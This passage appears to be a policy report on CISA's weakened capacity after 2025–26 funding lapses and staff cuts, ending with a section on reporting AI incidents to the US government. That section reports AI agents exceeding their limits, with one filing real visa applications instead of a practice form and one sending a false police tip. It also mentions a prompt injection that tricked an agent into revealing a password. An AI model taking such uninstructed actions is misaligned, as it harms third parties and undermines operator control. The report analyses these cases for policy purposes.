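Those who stayed worked without pay at first. The administration used money from a 2025 spending law to pay some 70,000 law enforcement staff during the lapses, but most of CISA's staff did not qualify. On 3 April 2026, seven weeks into the third lapse, Trump ordered DHS to pay all its employees from that money. CISA's responders could not have counted on this when the lapse began in February. Congress had provided the money for costs connected with border security, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether existing law allowed its use for the whole department's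 salaries.

Between the lapses, CISA operated under stopgap laws called continuing resolutions. These let most existing work go on, but they limit hiring, training and purchasing, block most new grants and generally bar agencies from starting new projects. CISA therefore spent seven months either without funding or with little freedom to rebuild, while also dealing with the layoffs the administration had announced during the first lapse. The stopgaps also delayed many of the grants that state and local governments were supposed to use in place of the old arrangement with MS-ISAC.

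### The law that protects companies when they share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, expired on the day the autumn shutdown began. Congress had set it to expire after ten years. The act protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another.

The law that ended the shutdown revived the act on 12 November 2025 and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A later extension ran to the end of September (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In September, Congress extended the act again, to 11 December, in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

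For six weeks, a company deciding whether to pass on a warning had to consider whether it could be sued for doing so. A Senate bill would have restored the protection retroactively, but companies could not rely on that. Warnings shared before October were less of a worry, because the act still protects information that companies exchanged before it expired. A company reporting its own incident to CISA could also ask for confidentiality under a separate programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.

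The consequences seem to have been fairly mild. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, as saying he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is plausible, since established members already have contracts and habits, while a newcomer's lawyers will look first at what the law guarantees. Daniel speaks for companies that had already chosen to share, so he may not see most of those that decided against it.

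A long-term renewal has support in both parties, and the House homeland security committee approved one unanimously in 2025. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the corresponding Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on government attempts to restrict speech, such as official pressure on social media companies. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency, whose past work on online falsehoods Paul strongly opposes. Paul's concern about speech may deserve its own law, but it has little to do with whether companies can safely share lists of suspicious network addresses.

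In November 2026, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the act for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress had not renewed the act by late November. Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which could make a long renewal easier. Until then, the protection depends on stopgap bills, and another funding dispute could again suspend the act and most of CISA's work at the same time.

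### The reporting rule that keeps moving

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was supposed to make CISA less dependent on voluntary reports. Infrastructure operators will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The law covers 16 sectors of the economy, as Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) explains. But the duties don't begin until CISA issues a final rule defining which organisations and incidents are covered.

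CISA published its proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. In September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda moved the expected date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). The third funding lapse, which arose from a dispute over immigration enforcement, then helped to delay the rule further. Gottumukkala had warned in February that CISA would have to pause work on it, and the agency could not hold planned public meetings about it until June. In July the administration set a new target of September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

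CISA also had better reasons for the delay. Many commenters wanted the proposed rule to cover fewer organisations, require less work and fit better with other federal reporting rules. A bank under attack, for example, should not have to spend its first hours describing the same events to several agencies in different formats. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If the extra year produces a rule that companies can follow during an emergency, CISA may receive more useful reports than under the original version.

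CISA's final incident reporting rule will probably be narrower than the proposal, but outsiders can't tell by how much because CISA didn't publish the text when it sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that companies could still ask to meet with the reviewers, and that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks. Companies with lobbyists in Washington are better placed to use those meetings than a small-town water utility, which still doesn't know whether it will have to report.

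On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed version of its voluntary form. It asks whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, to describe the attacker's actions. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA did not say whether it would use the same form for compulsory reports.

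The final rule was still under White House review on 10 November, more than a year after the legal deadline and more than a month after the latest target date. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

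## Evidence on whether CISA's service got worse

CISA lost about a third of its staff and several of the arrangements through which it helped outsiders. Those losses alone don't prove that its service got worse, because it may have lost people it didn't need or dropped work that few organisations used. The evidence suggests that CISA's routine output held up in 2025, but that the parts of its service that rely on personal contact got worse. Its warnings to organisations facing a ransomware attack slowed by about half, and many people who had worked closely with the agency found it harder to reach. How much damage this did is unknown, partly because CISA does not publish the figures needed to measure it.

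### CISA's own figures

CISA reviews its work every year but does not always count the same things. The table combines its 2024 review with highlights of its 2025 review, listed in HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. Cyble, a security company, counted the additions to CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The remaining figures come from Cybersecurity Dive, Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure* and Risky Business, a security news service. Some figures cover fiscal years and others calendar years.

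| Output | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of a ransomware attack in its early stages | 1,200+ | 2,131 by November | No yearly total |
| Warnings of weaknesses that ransomware gangs use | 1,700+ | 1,200 | No figure |
| Additions to the exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue | 187 | 185 | 245 |
| Alerts, advisories and other publications | No figure | Almost 1,300 | 1,600+ |
| Malicious connections blocked on federal networks | No figure | 1.26 billion | 2.62 billion |
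| Incidents assessed by the operations center | No figure | No figure | 30,000+ |
| Contacts with water utilities | About 1,700 | 3,400+ | No figure |

Yearly totals for 2026 are not yet available.

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is the best evidence that the agency kept up. CISA added 32% more vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, with far fewer staff. The work takes skilled people, because someone has to confirm that attackers are using a flaw before it is added. But the number of additions also depends on how many flaws attackers exploit, and CISA could add more entries while taking longer over each one.

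The other increases, in publications and blocked malicious connections, are less informative. Neither does much for a water utility that needs to speak to someone. The 2024 count of publications also covers only cyber products from one part of the agency, whereas the 2025 count seems to cover products of every kind, possibly including new guides on drones. Automatic filters block the malicious connections, and about seven-eighths of those blocked in 2025 were on federal networks rather than in critical infrastructure.

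The 30,000 incidents do show that operations center staff were still handling reports, though many of these may have come from federal agencies, which have to report. Response time matters most to an engineer who needs urgent help, but there is no public measure of it because neither year's figures include how long anyone waited for a reply.

CISA also led 148 security exercises in 2025. This was probably a decline, though 2025 had no national election to prepare for. CISA had run 200 exercises for election officials alone in 2023 and 2024, and another 27 for schools in 2024.

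CISA can still act quickly in an emergency. In September 2025 it issued an emergency directive, which orders federal civilian agencies to deal with a serious threat at once, about vulnerabilities in Cisco equipment (CISA's home page, *Emergency Directive to Address Cisco Vulnerabilities*). It issued another urgent notice about Cisco equipment in February 2026, two weeks into a funding lapse, according to ASIS International. A new standing order on which vulnerabilities agencies should fix first, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, followed later that year (NASCUS, *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*). A yearly count of such orders would add little, because it would mostly reflect how many emergencies there were.

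CISA's 2025 highlights leave out most of the figures on help for outsiders that it gave for 2024. They omit the number of ransomware warnings, which both previous reviews included, and the number of cases in which CISA worked with a manufacturer to fix a flaw. They also give no count of contacts with water utilities, hospitals and schools. CISA attributes changes in its yearly goals to new threats and the administration's policies, which may explain the omissions.

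### The ransomware warnings

The best-documented of those services is the ransomware warning programme. It works because criminals usually need time inside a network before they can steal or lock the data. CISA receives tips from security researchers, cybersecurity firms, internet infrastructure companies and US intelligence agencies. Its field staff then contact the victim and explain what to do, or a partner agency does so if the victim is abroad, as SecurityWeek described in the programme's early days.

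CISA started its pre-ransomware notification programme in late 2022. In the first months of 2023 it warned more than 60 organisations, according to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023). By the end of that year it had sent more than 1,200 warnings, including over 150 to American healthcare organisations, and had shared 294 alerts with 27 other countries. The number of warnings rose by more than three-quarters in 2024.

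CISA has not published how many warnings it sent in 2025, but two running totals allow an estimate. By November 2024 the agency had sent 3,368 warnings since the programme began. In an August 2025 interview, David Stern, who ran the programme, put the total at more than 4,300 (summarised in DeGrazia, *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*). The difference is about 930 warnings in roughly nine months, or just over 100 a month, compared with about 200 a month in 2024.

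The estimate is rough because the dates are approximate and Stern may have quoted a total that was already some months old. If the total was current, the monthly rate fell by about a third even on the assumptions most favourable to CISA. Staff losses could explain the fall, but so could fewer tips or fewer attacks that researchers could detect. Stern's departure does not explain it, because he was still in his job.

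Shortly before the October 2025 shutdown, DHS ordered him to take a job at the Federal Emergency Management Agency in Boston or resign. He fought the order for months and resigned on 19 December, Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing people familiar with the matter.

Stern was the only CISA employee sending the warnings. If that was also true in 2024, he sent nearly ten every working day that year. The programme relied just as heavily on researchers who trusted him with their tips. One person familiar with it said his relationships "won't be portable to someone new", and another said the private groups supplying most of the information were reconsidering how they dealt with CISA.

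CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that the programme "has not stopped" and remained a key part of the agency's work against ransomware. One of the sources said CISA was preparing several people to take over. That would be safer than relying on one employee, and earlier leaders deserve some of the blame for letting a national service depend on him. But no later count appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tips have continued under his successors.

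DHS put the programme at risk by ordering one person to take another job, without closing the programme or cutting its budget. Such an order requires no vote or public notice.

CISA estimated that the warnings had prevented more than $9 billion in damage by August 2025, or about $2.1 million per warning. If it had kept up its 2024 pace over the previous nine months, it would have sent roughly 870 more, worth $1.8 billion at that rate. That figure probably far overstates the harm from the slowdown, because CISA was valuing its own work, some victims would have noticed the intruders without a warning, and the slowdown may partly reflect fewer attacks.

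### The end of six free assessments

In late August 2026 CISA ended six kinds of cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had offered free to infrastructure operators. This is direct evidence of reduced service, because a small utility can no longer get these assessments from CISA.

CISA said it was removing redundant services, McKay reported. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that concerns about workload prompted the decision. Both explanations may be true, since an overworked agency would sensibly drop overlapping services first. Tatyana Bolton, who leads the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for industrial equipment security, told Geller that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". But a lack of staff seems a more likely cause than a lack of money, because Congress had cut CISA's funding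 by 9%, while its workforce had shrunk by almost a third.

It is harder to say how many organisations will miss the assessments, because CISA has not given comparable figures for the six kinds it ended. It carried out more than 240 assessments against its basic security goals in 2023, and over 700 cyber assessments for election offices across 2023 and 2024. Healey (2026) argued in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* that the loss of the six leaves critical infrastructure vulnerable and that something better must replace them. A better replacement would be a reasonable outcome, but CISA ended the old assessments before anyone had provided one.

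### What people who deal with CISA have noticed

*Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, published by the news site CyberScoop in February 2026, draws on interviews about CISA's first year under the second Trump administration. The interviewees were members of Congress from both parties, former officials and people in industry, and many spoke anonymously. They broadly agreed that the agency was much weaker, even at coordinating with industry and protecting federal networks.

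The most useful testimony describes specific changes. One industry source who used to meet senior CISA officials regularly could no longer get a response. Another said it was "not clear who's there" when organisations want to contact the agency. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the healthcare industry's information-sharing center, had noticed fewer briefings and fewer joint problem-solving calls. A former CISA official said the remaining staff were overstretched and that several regions had lost the people who maintained relationships with companies.

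Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House homeland security committee, said that many of CISA's "best and brightest" had left. His view carries some weight because he was criticising his own party's administration, but he expected a confirmed director to improve matters.

CyberScoop did not survey a representative sample, and people with complaints are usually more willing to talk. Some interviewees also had something to gain. Jeff Greene, CISA's former head of cybersecurity, and Caitlin Durkovich, a former White House official, had recently founded a firm that sells services CISA has scaled back. Greene acknowledged that CISA was still producing good reports and that he could not know how the volume compared with before.

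Others were more positive. Kate DiEmidio, who once ran CISA's relations with Congress, said its cyber teams had been "incredible" during several incidents in the summer of 2025, working evenings and weekends. She also thought election security had previously had more staff than other sectors that needed help. Her account is compatible with the complaints, since CISA's responders may have worked hard on the largest incidents while colleagues stopped returning routine calls.

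According to ASIS International, three election technology firms told Votebeat, a news service that covers elections, that they had begun sharing less of their sensitive information with CISA. Some feared that data on their vulnerabilities could leak or be used against them. This is better evidence than reports of a general loss of confidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct. But only three firms said this, all anonymously, and they work in the area where the administration has been most hostile to CISA's past work.

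CISA did not open its usual Election Day situation room in 2025. It offered election offices more support before the 2026 midterms, but some officials said the help came too late for their preparations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. Officials warned that the staff cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

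### Two requests from Congress

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pressed CISA on whether its staff cuts had weakened support for the states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). According to Greig, industry leaders and state and local officials had told a senator, apparently Warner, about "reduced responsiveness and support" and disrupted services. CISA does not appear to have published a reply.

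In an August letter, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job and respond to new threats. They complained that Congress did not know enough about the administration's changes (Geller (2026), in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*) and wanted to know which capabilities the agency had lost (DiMolfetta (2026), in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). That month, the GAO had not yet decided whether to do the study, and CISA did not respond to Greig's questions about the letter.

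A GAO study would be more useful than more interviews, because GAO auditors can examine an agency's internal records. But it would probably take many months, and CISA will have changed again by then.

### CISA's answer

CISA's leaders deny that the agency has abandoned anything essential. Madhu Gottumukkala, its acting director until February 2026, said it had "sharpened its mission", according to Cybersecurity Dive. He told CyberScoop that the critics were "a small minority who are upset that accountability and reform have come". His description of the critics is hard to reconcile with the range of people CyberScoop interviewed, who included the Republican chairman of the committee that oversees CISA.

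His successor, Nick Andersen, has been more open about the shortage of staff. In August 2026 he told a security conference that CISA was "ruthlessly prioritizing" new hires, McKay reported, and in September he asked whether he had the right people in the right roles to meet new threats. Putting scarce staff where they are most useful is sensible, and the urgent directives suggest that CISA has protected some of its most important work. But DHS did not follow this principle with the ransomware programme, which CISA called a key element of its work. The department ordered the only person who sent the warnings to move to another agency or resign.

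In October 2026 CISA published a strategy that runs to 2030. In it, the agency promises closer partnerships and an effort to stay ahead of new threats (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). *CISA Unveils 2030 Strategy to Shift U.S. Cyber Defense* (CircleID) describes this as a move towards removing threats before they do damage. The strategy also sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities and reporting on progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

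Two weeks later, Andersen told senior leaders in an internal memo to consider the agency's new priorities in every decision (Geller (2026), *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Guidance to staff, which may be the same document, listed CISA's own ability to respond among the things senior officials need to know about (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

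The reviews could be the most useful step CISA has taken since the cuts, because managers will have to find out what their teams can still do. Their value to outsiders will depend on what CISA publishes and which baseline it chooses. If CISA measures progress from October 2026, after most of the losses, it could report steady improvement while still offering less than it did in 2024. A new director could also replace the strategy before the year is over.

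### Why harm is hard to trace to the cuts

Even if CISA's service got worse, attackers may not have done more damage as a result. The usual test would compare organisations that lost CISA's help with similar ones that kept it, but the agency shrank for the whole country at once. Foreign countries make a poor comparison group, since Risky Business describes the ransomware warning programme as unique among the world's cybersecurity agencies.

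Comparing CISA with its own past can also mislead. Between 2023 and 2024, its warnings about security weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit fell by about 30%, even though the agency was still growing. If the same drop had come a year later, many people would have blamed the cuts.

The threats were also changing. Cyble recorded 37% more ransomware incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers report increased ransomware and hacktivist activities targeting industrial systems in 2025*. But in a separate annual count of attacks with physical effects, discussed by industrial security specialist Dale Peterson (2026), ransomware incidents that affected operations fell from 45 to 23. Neither figure is strong evidence about CISA's service, because neither separates the organisations CISA would have helped from everyone else.

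Greig reported that by August 2026 federal agencies were warning that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against critical infrastructure. If successful attacks rise this year, more capable attackers could be the cause as easily as a weaker CISA.

Many failures also go unrecorded. A company that gets no answer and gives up does not appear in CISA's statistics, and a hospital that never receives a warning cannot know that a better-staffed programme would have sent one. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* points out that federal efforts often depend on private companies' willingness to report incidents quickly. If companies trust CISA less, they will report fewer incidents, and the drop could be mistaken for a fall in attacks.

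This evidence limits the administration's case as much as its critics'. No damage has been proven, but that does not show that CISA could spare the people it lost. The case that service declined is considerably stronger, because CISA has ended assessments, its warnings have measurably slowed, and people with different interests have made similar complaints.

### Records that could settle the question

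CISA probably already holds most of the necessary records. For each incident report, it would need to release the time the report arrived, the time a person first replied, and whether the organisation asked for technical help and received it. Monthly averages from January 2024 on would show whether waiting times rose after the departures of spring 2025, and monthly counts would show how many requests for help CISA turned down. It could publish these figures without naming any victim.

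For the ransomware programme, the most important missing number is how many tips CISA received. If tips fell along with warnings, the people who supply them were probably seeing or sharing less, but if tips held steady while warnings fell, CISA was failing to pass them on. It would also help to know how many organisations received a warning in time and how many lost their data anyway.

CISA lost about 41% of its cybersecurity advisers, probably unevenly across the states, so researchers may also have a partial comparison group. They could compare states that lost most of their advisers with states that kept them, after checking that attacks in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2025. Insurance claims would be a good measure of damage, because an insured company has a strong reason to report an attack to its insurer even if it never calls CISA.

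Compulsory reporting would give a fuller count of attacks once the rule takes effect. But there will be no comparable count from before the cuts, so the GAO or CISA would still have to reconstruct the earlier years from CISA's files.

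## Reporting AI incidents to the US government

Companies can easily find out that CISA takes reports of ordinary cyberattacks, but AI developers have had much less guidance on reporting misbehavior by their own models. In October 2026 the AI center, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for developers that include notifying the government of such incidents. California already requires developers of the most powerful models to report the most serious of these incidents to the state, and New York will impose a similar requirement from January 2027.

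### From the AI Action Plan to a workshop

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the government should promote including AI incidents in existing response doctrine and practice. According to the passages that Raunak and Cihon presented, the plan told NIST, including its AI center, to work with industry to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment, such as the "fly-away kit" of portable gear that a team takes to a victim's site. Both instructions assume that somebody already responds to incidents and needs better preparation, and neither names an office that an AI developer should call.

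NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Raunak and Cihon asked participants whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from others, and outlined two projects. One would update cybersecurity response practices to cover attacks on AI. The other would recommend how to respond when misuse or malfunction of AI causes harm, particularly to national security or public safety.

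The project on misuse and malfunction has less to build on. Another set of slides from the workshop, published by NIST, advises governments to "leverage existing institutional strength" when they organise incident response. CISA is the obvious institution for an attack on an AI system. No federal body has a comparable record of helping a developer whose model has malfunctioned without being attacked, and most of the people who would know what to do work for the developers. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. It named incident response as one of the key capacities the government needs.

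On 2 November NIST announced Internal Report 8621, which sets out the workshop's main findings and participants' views. The announcement lists "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction, which suggests that AI agents acting on their own had become a more prominent concern since May. It also lists work that remained to be done fifteen months after the Action Plan, including on how to share information about incidents and how to divide responsibility among the companies that build models, the companies that deploy them and the users.

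### What counts as a control incident

In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted real visa applications during a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

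NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has placed on it. These limits, explicit or implicit, may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of the agent. Such an event is a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

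"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The water utility whose agent gave away a password had a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident, because the instructions hidden in the email came from an attacker. In a cybersecurity incident the target is a system or its information, while in a control incident the AI is the source of the trouble, though an event can be both.

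The table applies the definition to the visa case and five invented or simplified ones.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its practice form and submits a real one | Yes | Nobody told it to |
| An agent breaks into another company's server uninstructed | Yes | It is a cybersecurity incident as well |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it | Probably a near-miss | The limit held, but might not next time |
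| Hidden instructions trick an agent into revealing a password | No | An attacker directed it |
| A criminal gets a model's help with a weapon | No | The criminal directed it |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Probably not | It has no defined task to stray from |

In May, Raunak and Cihon counted the case of the criminal and the chatbot as an AI incident, so the October practices cover only part of their second project. A developer that discovers such a case has no comparable federal guidance on reporting it.

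The definition also makes companies hard to compare, because it measures an agent against its own operator's limits. A developer that sets strict limits and monitors compliance closely will record more control incidents than one that sets few. Including implicit limits helps a little, but the developer largely decides what it had implied. If officials judged how dangerous a company is by its number of reports, they would discourage the most careful companies from reporting.

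Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty testing environments, not from models outsmarting the people testing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented these failures. This seems a fair description of the incident in which a practice form failed to load while the real one was within reach. But it doesn't weaken the case for reporting, since other developers may have made the same mistake in their own tests and could check for it if they knew. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime.

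### Whom to notify

The last stage of the practices is to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that there are channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A developer therefore knows which agencies take reports, but will find it harder to tell which to contact first, whether that agency will tell the other two, and who would act on the report.

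In its announcement, the NSA "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and expected those that did to be better prepared to contain and report incidents (NSA, 2026). The announcement included no contact or deadline for reports, no promise of confidentiality and no mention of a team on duty to respond.

CISA is the best equipped of the three agencies to answer an urgent call because its operations center is always open. But none of the incident types on its new form (malware, deception, hacking and insiders) describes an agent that submits a visa application because its practice copy didn't load. The AI center's specialists would best understand what the agent did, but the center has little money for a staffed desk. The NSA has technical skill and a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the practices, but some companies may hesitate to tell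 an intelligence agency about their weaknesses.

A water utility may need outsiders to remove an intruder from its network, but an AI developer can normally shut down its own agent and understands it better than any official does. The government would mostly help by finding out which agencies or companies the agent had contacted, telling other developers what to look for in their logs, and noticing when several developers reported the same behaviour. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, while a single strange event is easy to dismiss. This work needs fewer people on call overnight than CISA's usual response does, but it needs analysts who stay long enough to recognise recurring failures.

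### The White House's demand

The White House has also started building its own reporting route. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The visa applications prompted this first "action" by the task force, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. At its first formal meeting the following week, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how developers should alert the government to breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices the day after the meeting.

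Michael's process is supposed to cover more than control incidents, so the two routes will overlap. A developer whose agent broke into an outside server could end up reporting the break-in to three agencies under the practices and to a fourth recipient under the White House process. The task force began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the details may become clearer in early 2027.

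CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describes reporting as voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies, and that was still the position a month after the task force's statement, according to Mascellino. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) uses the word "mandate", which suggests a legal duty, but a task force cannot fine a private company for failing to report unless a law already allows it.

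The administration can also pressure companies through export controls and other executive tools. Michael vowed in an interview to use these against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls already affected a new Anthropic model in June 2026. Developers would be unwise to treat the White House's demand as optional, even though they cannot yet look up exactly what it requires.

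A federal agency affected by an AI incident may have a firmer duty to report it than the developer does. Federal information security law requires civilian agencies to notify CISA about incidents involving their systems, and the legal definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies. An AI agent that files false forms on an agency's website might well meet that definition. But the agency can report only what it notices, and a false application from an AI may look much like any other bad application.

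### How quickly

In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A rule requiring companies to notify the government within hours of discovering an incident would have shortened only the last part of the delay. The same is true of a rule requiring them to report "immediately", if that means immediately after discovery. To warn the police in July, Anthropic would have needed to catch the agent's action when it happened. A reporting deadline may even give companies a small reason not to look too closely for incidents, because the time limit starts only when someone finds one.

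The case also shows why the practices are right to treat affected parties separately from the government. The police needed to know that the tip was false, and a report to NIST would have reached them only if someone there passed it on. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, thinks the practices still leave victims dangerously exposed. Victims do have little protection, because the request to developers is voluntary and a police department cannot ask about an incident it doesn't know has occurred.

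### Keeping a candid report confidential

A report that helps others prevent an incident can also hurt the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find this useful. Hoefer says researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, want reporting systems to cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports. Getting companies to report near-misses is hard, because a company that stays silent about one will often face no consequences.

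The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which can keep reports to CISA confidential, is for information about critical infrastructure. A report about an AI agent interfering with a power company's controls would presumably qualify, but one about an agent submitting a false tip on a police website might not. A developer reporting to NIST or the NSA would also want to know whether the same protection applied there.

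The task force appears to have recognised the problem. It has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. If that account is right, companies should welcome the change but be careful about how much they rely on it. Urging agencies to be lenient doesn't change the law. It would not stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general, and a later administration could drop the policy after a company had sent its report. Michael, who has threatened companies with export controls, is also a member of the task force offering this leniency.

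### What the states require

State law is more definite. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

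A developer covered by California's law therefore knows whom to tell and by when. The law also exempts the reports from the state's public records act, which partly addresses the confidentiality question, and allows the state to share them with the federal government. California could therefore inform federal agencies of a serious incident even if the developer had decided not to tell them directly.

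However, the state duty covers far fewer events than the federal request does. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Twenty incomplete visa applications or one false police tip would probably not qualify. Federal agencies want reports of such events, and even of near-misses, but companies can decline to send them. The mandatory state reports mostly cover events so serious that a company would struggle to keep them quiet.

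New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of warning people in time. It also leaves less time to work out what happened, and an AI agent's actions can take longer to reconstruct than the theft of a password. The usual solution is to send a short first notice and add the analysis later, as CISA already advises for cyberattacks.

Reporting by either deadline does not guarantee help. California's act requires an emergency office to receive the reports, but not to send AI specialists to the company or to anyone harmed. The warning in the workshop slides against confusing a reporting mandate with a capacity to respond also applies to states.

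### A company's choice in numbers

When no law requires a report, a company has to judge whether reporting is worth it. A simple inequality describes the choice. The company reports if

pB − qL > C

where p is the chance that the report brings useful help and B is what that help would be worth to the company. The chance that the information comes back to harm it is q, and L is the loss if it does. This could happen through a leak, a lawsuit or an official who uses the report in an unrelated dispute. C is the cost of preparing and sending the report.

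This example uses invented numbers, not measurements of CISA or any other agency. B is 100, L is 200 and C is 10, in any unit of value.

| Condition of the service | p | q | pB − qL | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and discreet | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90 − 10 = 80 | Yes |
| Less helpful, still discreet | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Yes |
| Still helpful, less discreet | 0.9 | 0.25 | 90 − 50 = 40 | Yes |
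| Less helpful and less discreet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 − 50 = 0 | No |

With the reliable service, the company comes out 70 ahead by reporting, after the cost of 10. With the worst service it would lose 10, so it doesn't report. If only staffing or only confidentiality had declined, it would still have come out 30 ahead. A government that looked at just one of the two could conclude each time that the service was still good enough, and then find that the reports had stopped.

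Losing experienced responders mainly lowers p, while letting more offices see the reports or changing what the service is for mainly raises q. Because L is twice B in this example, a rise of one percentage point in q does as much damage as a fall of two points in p.

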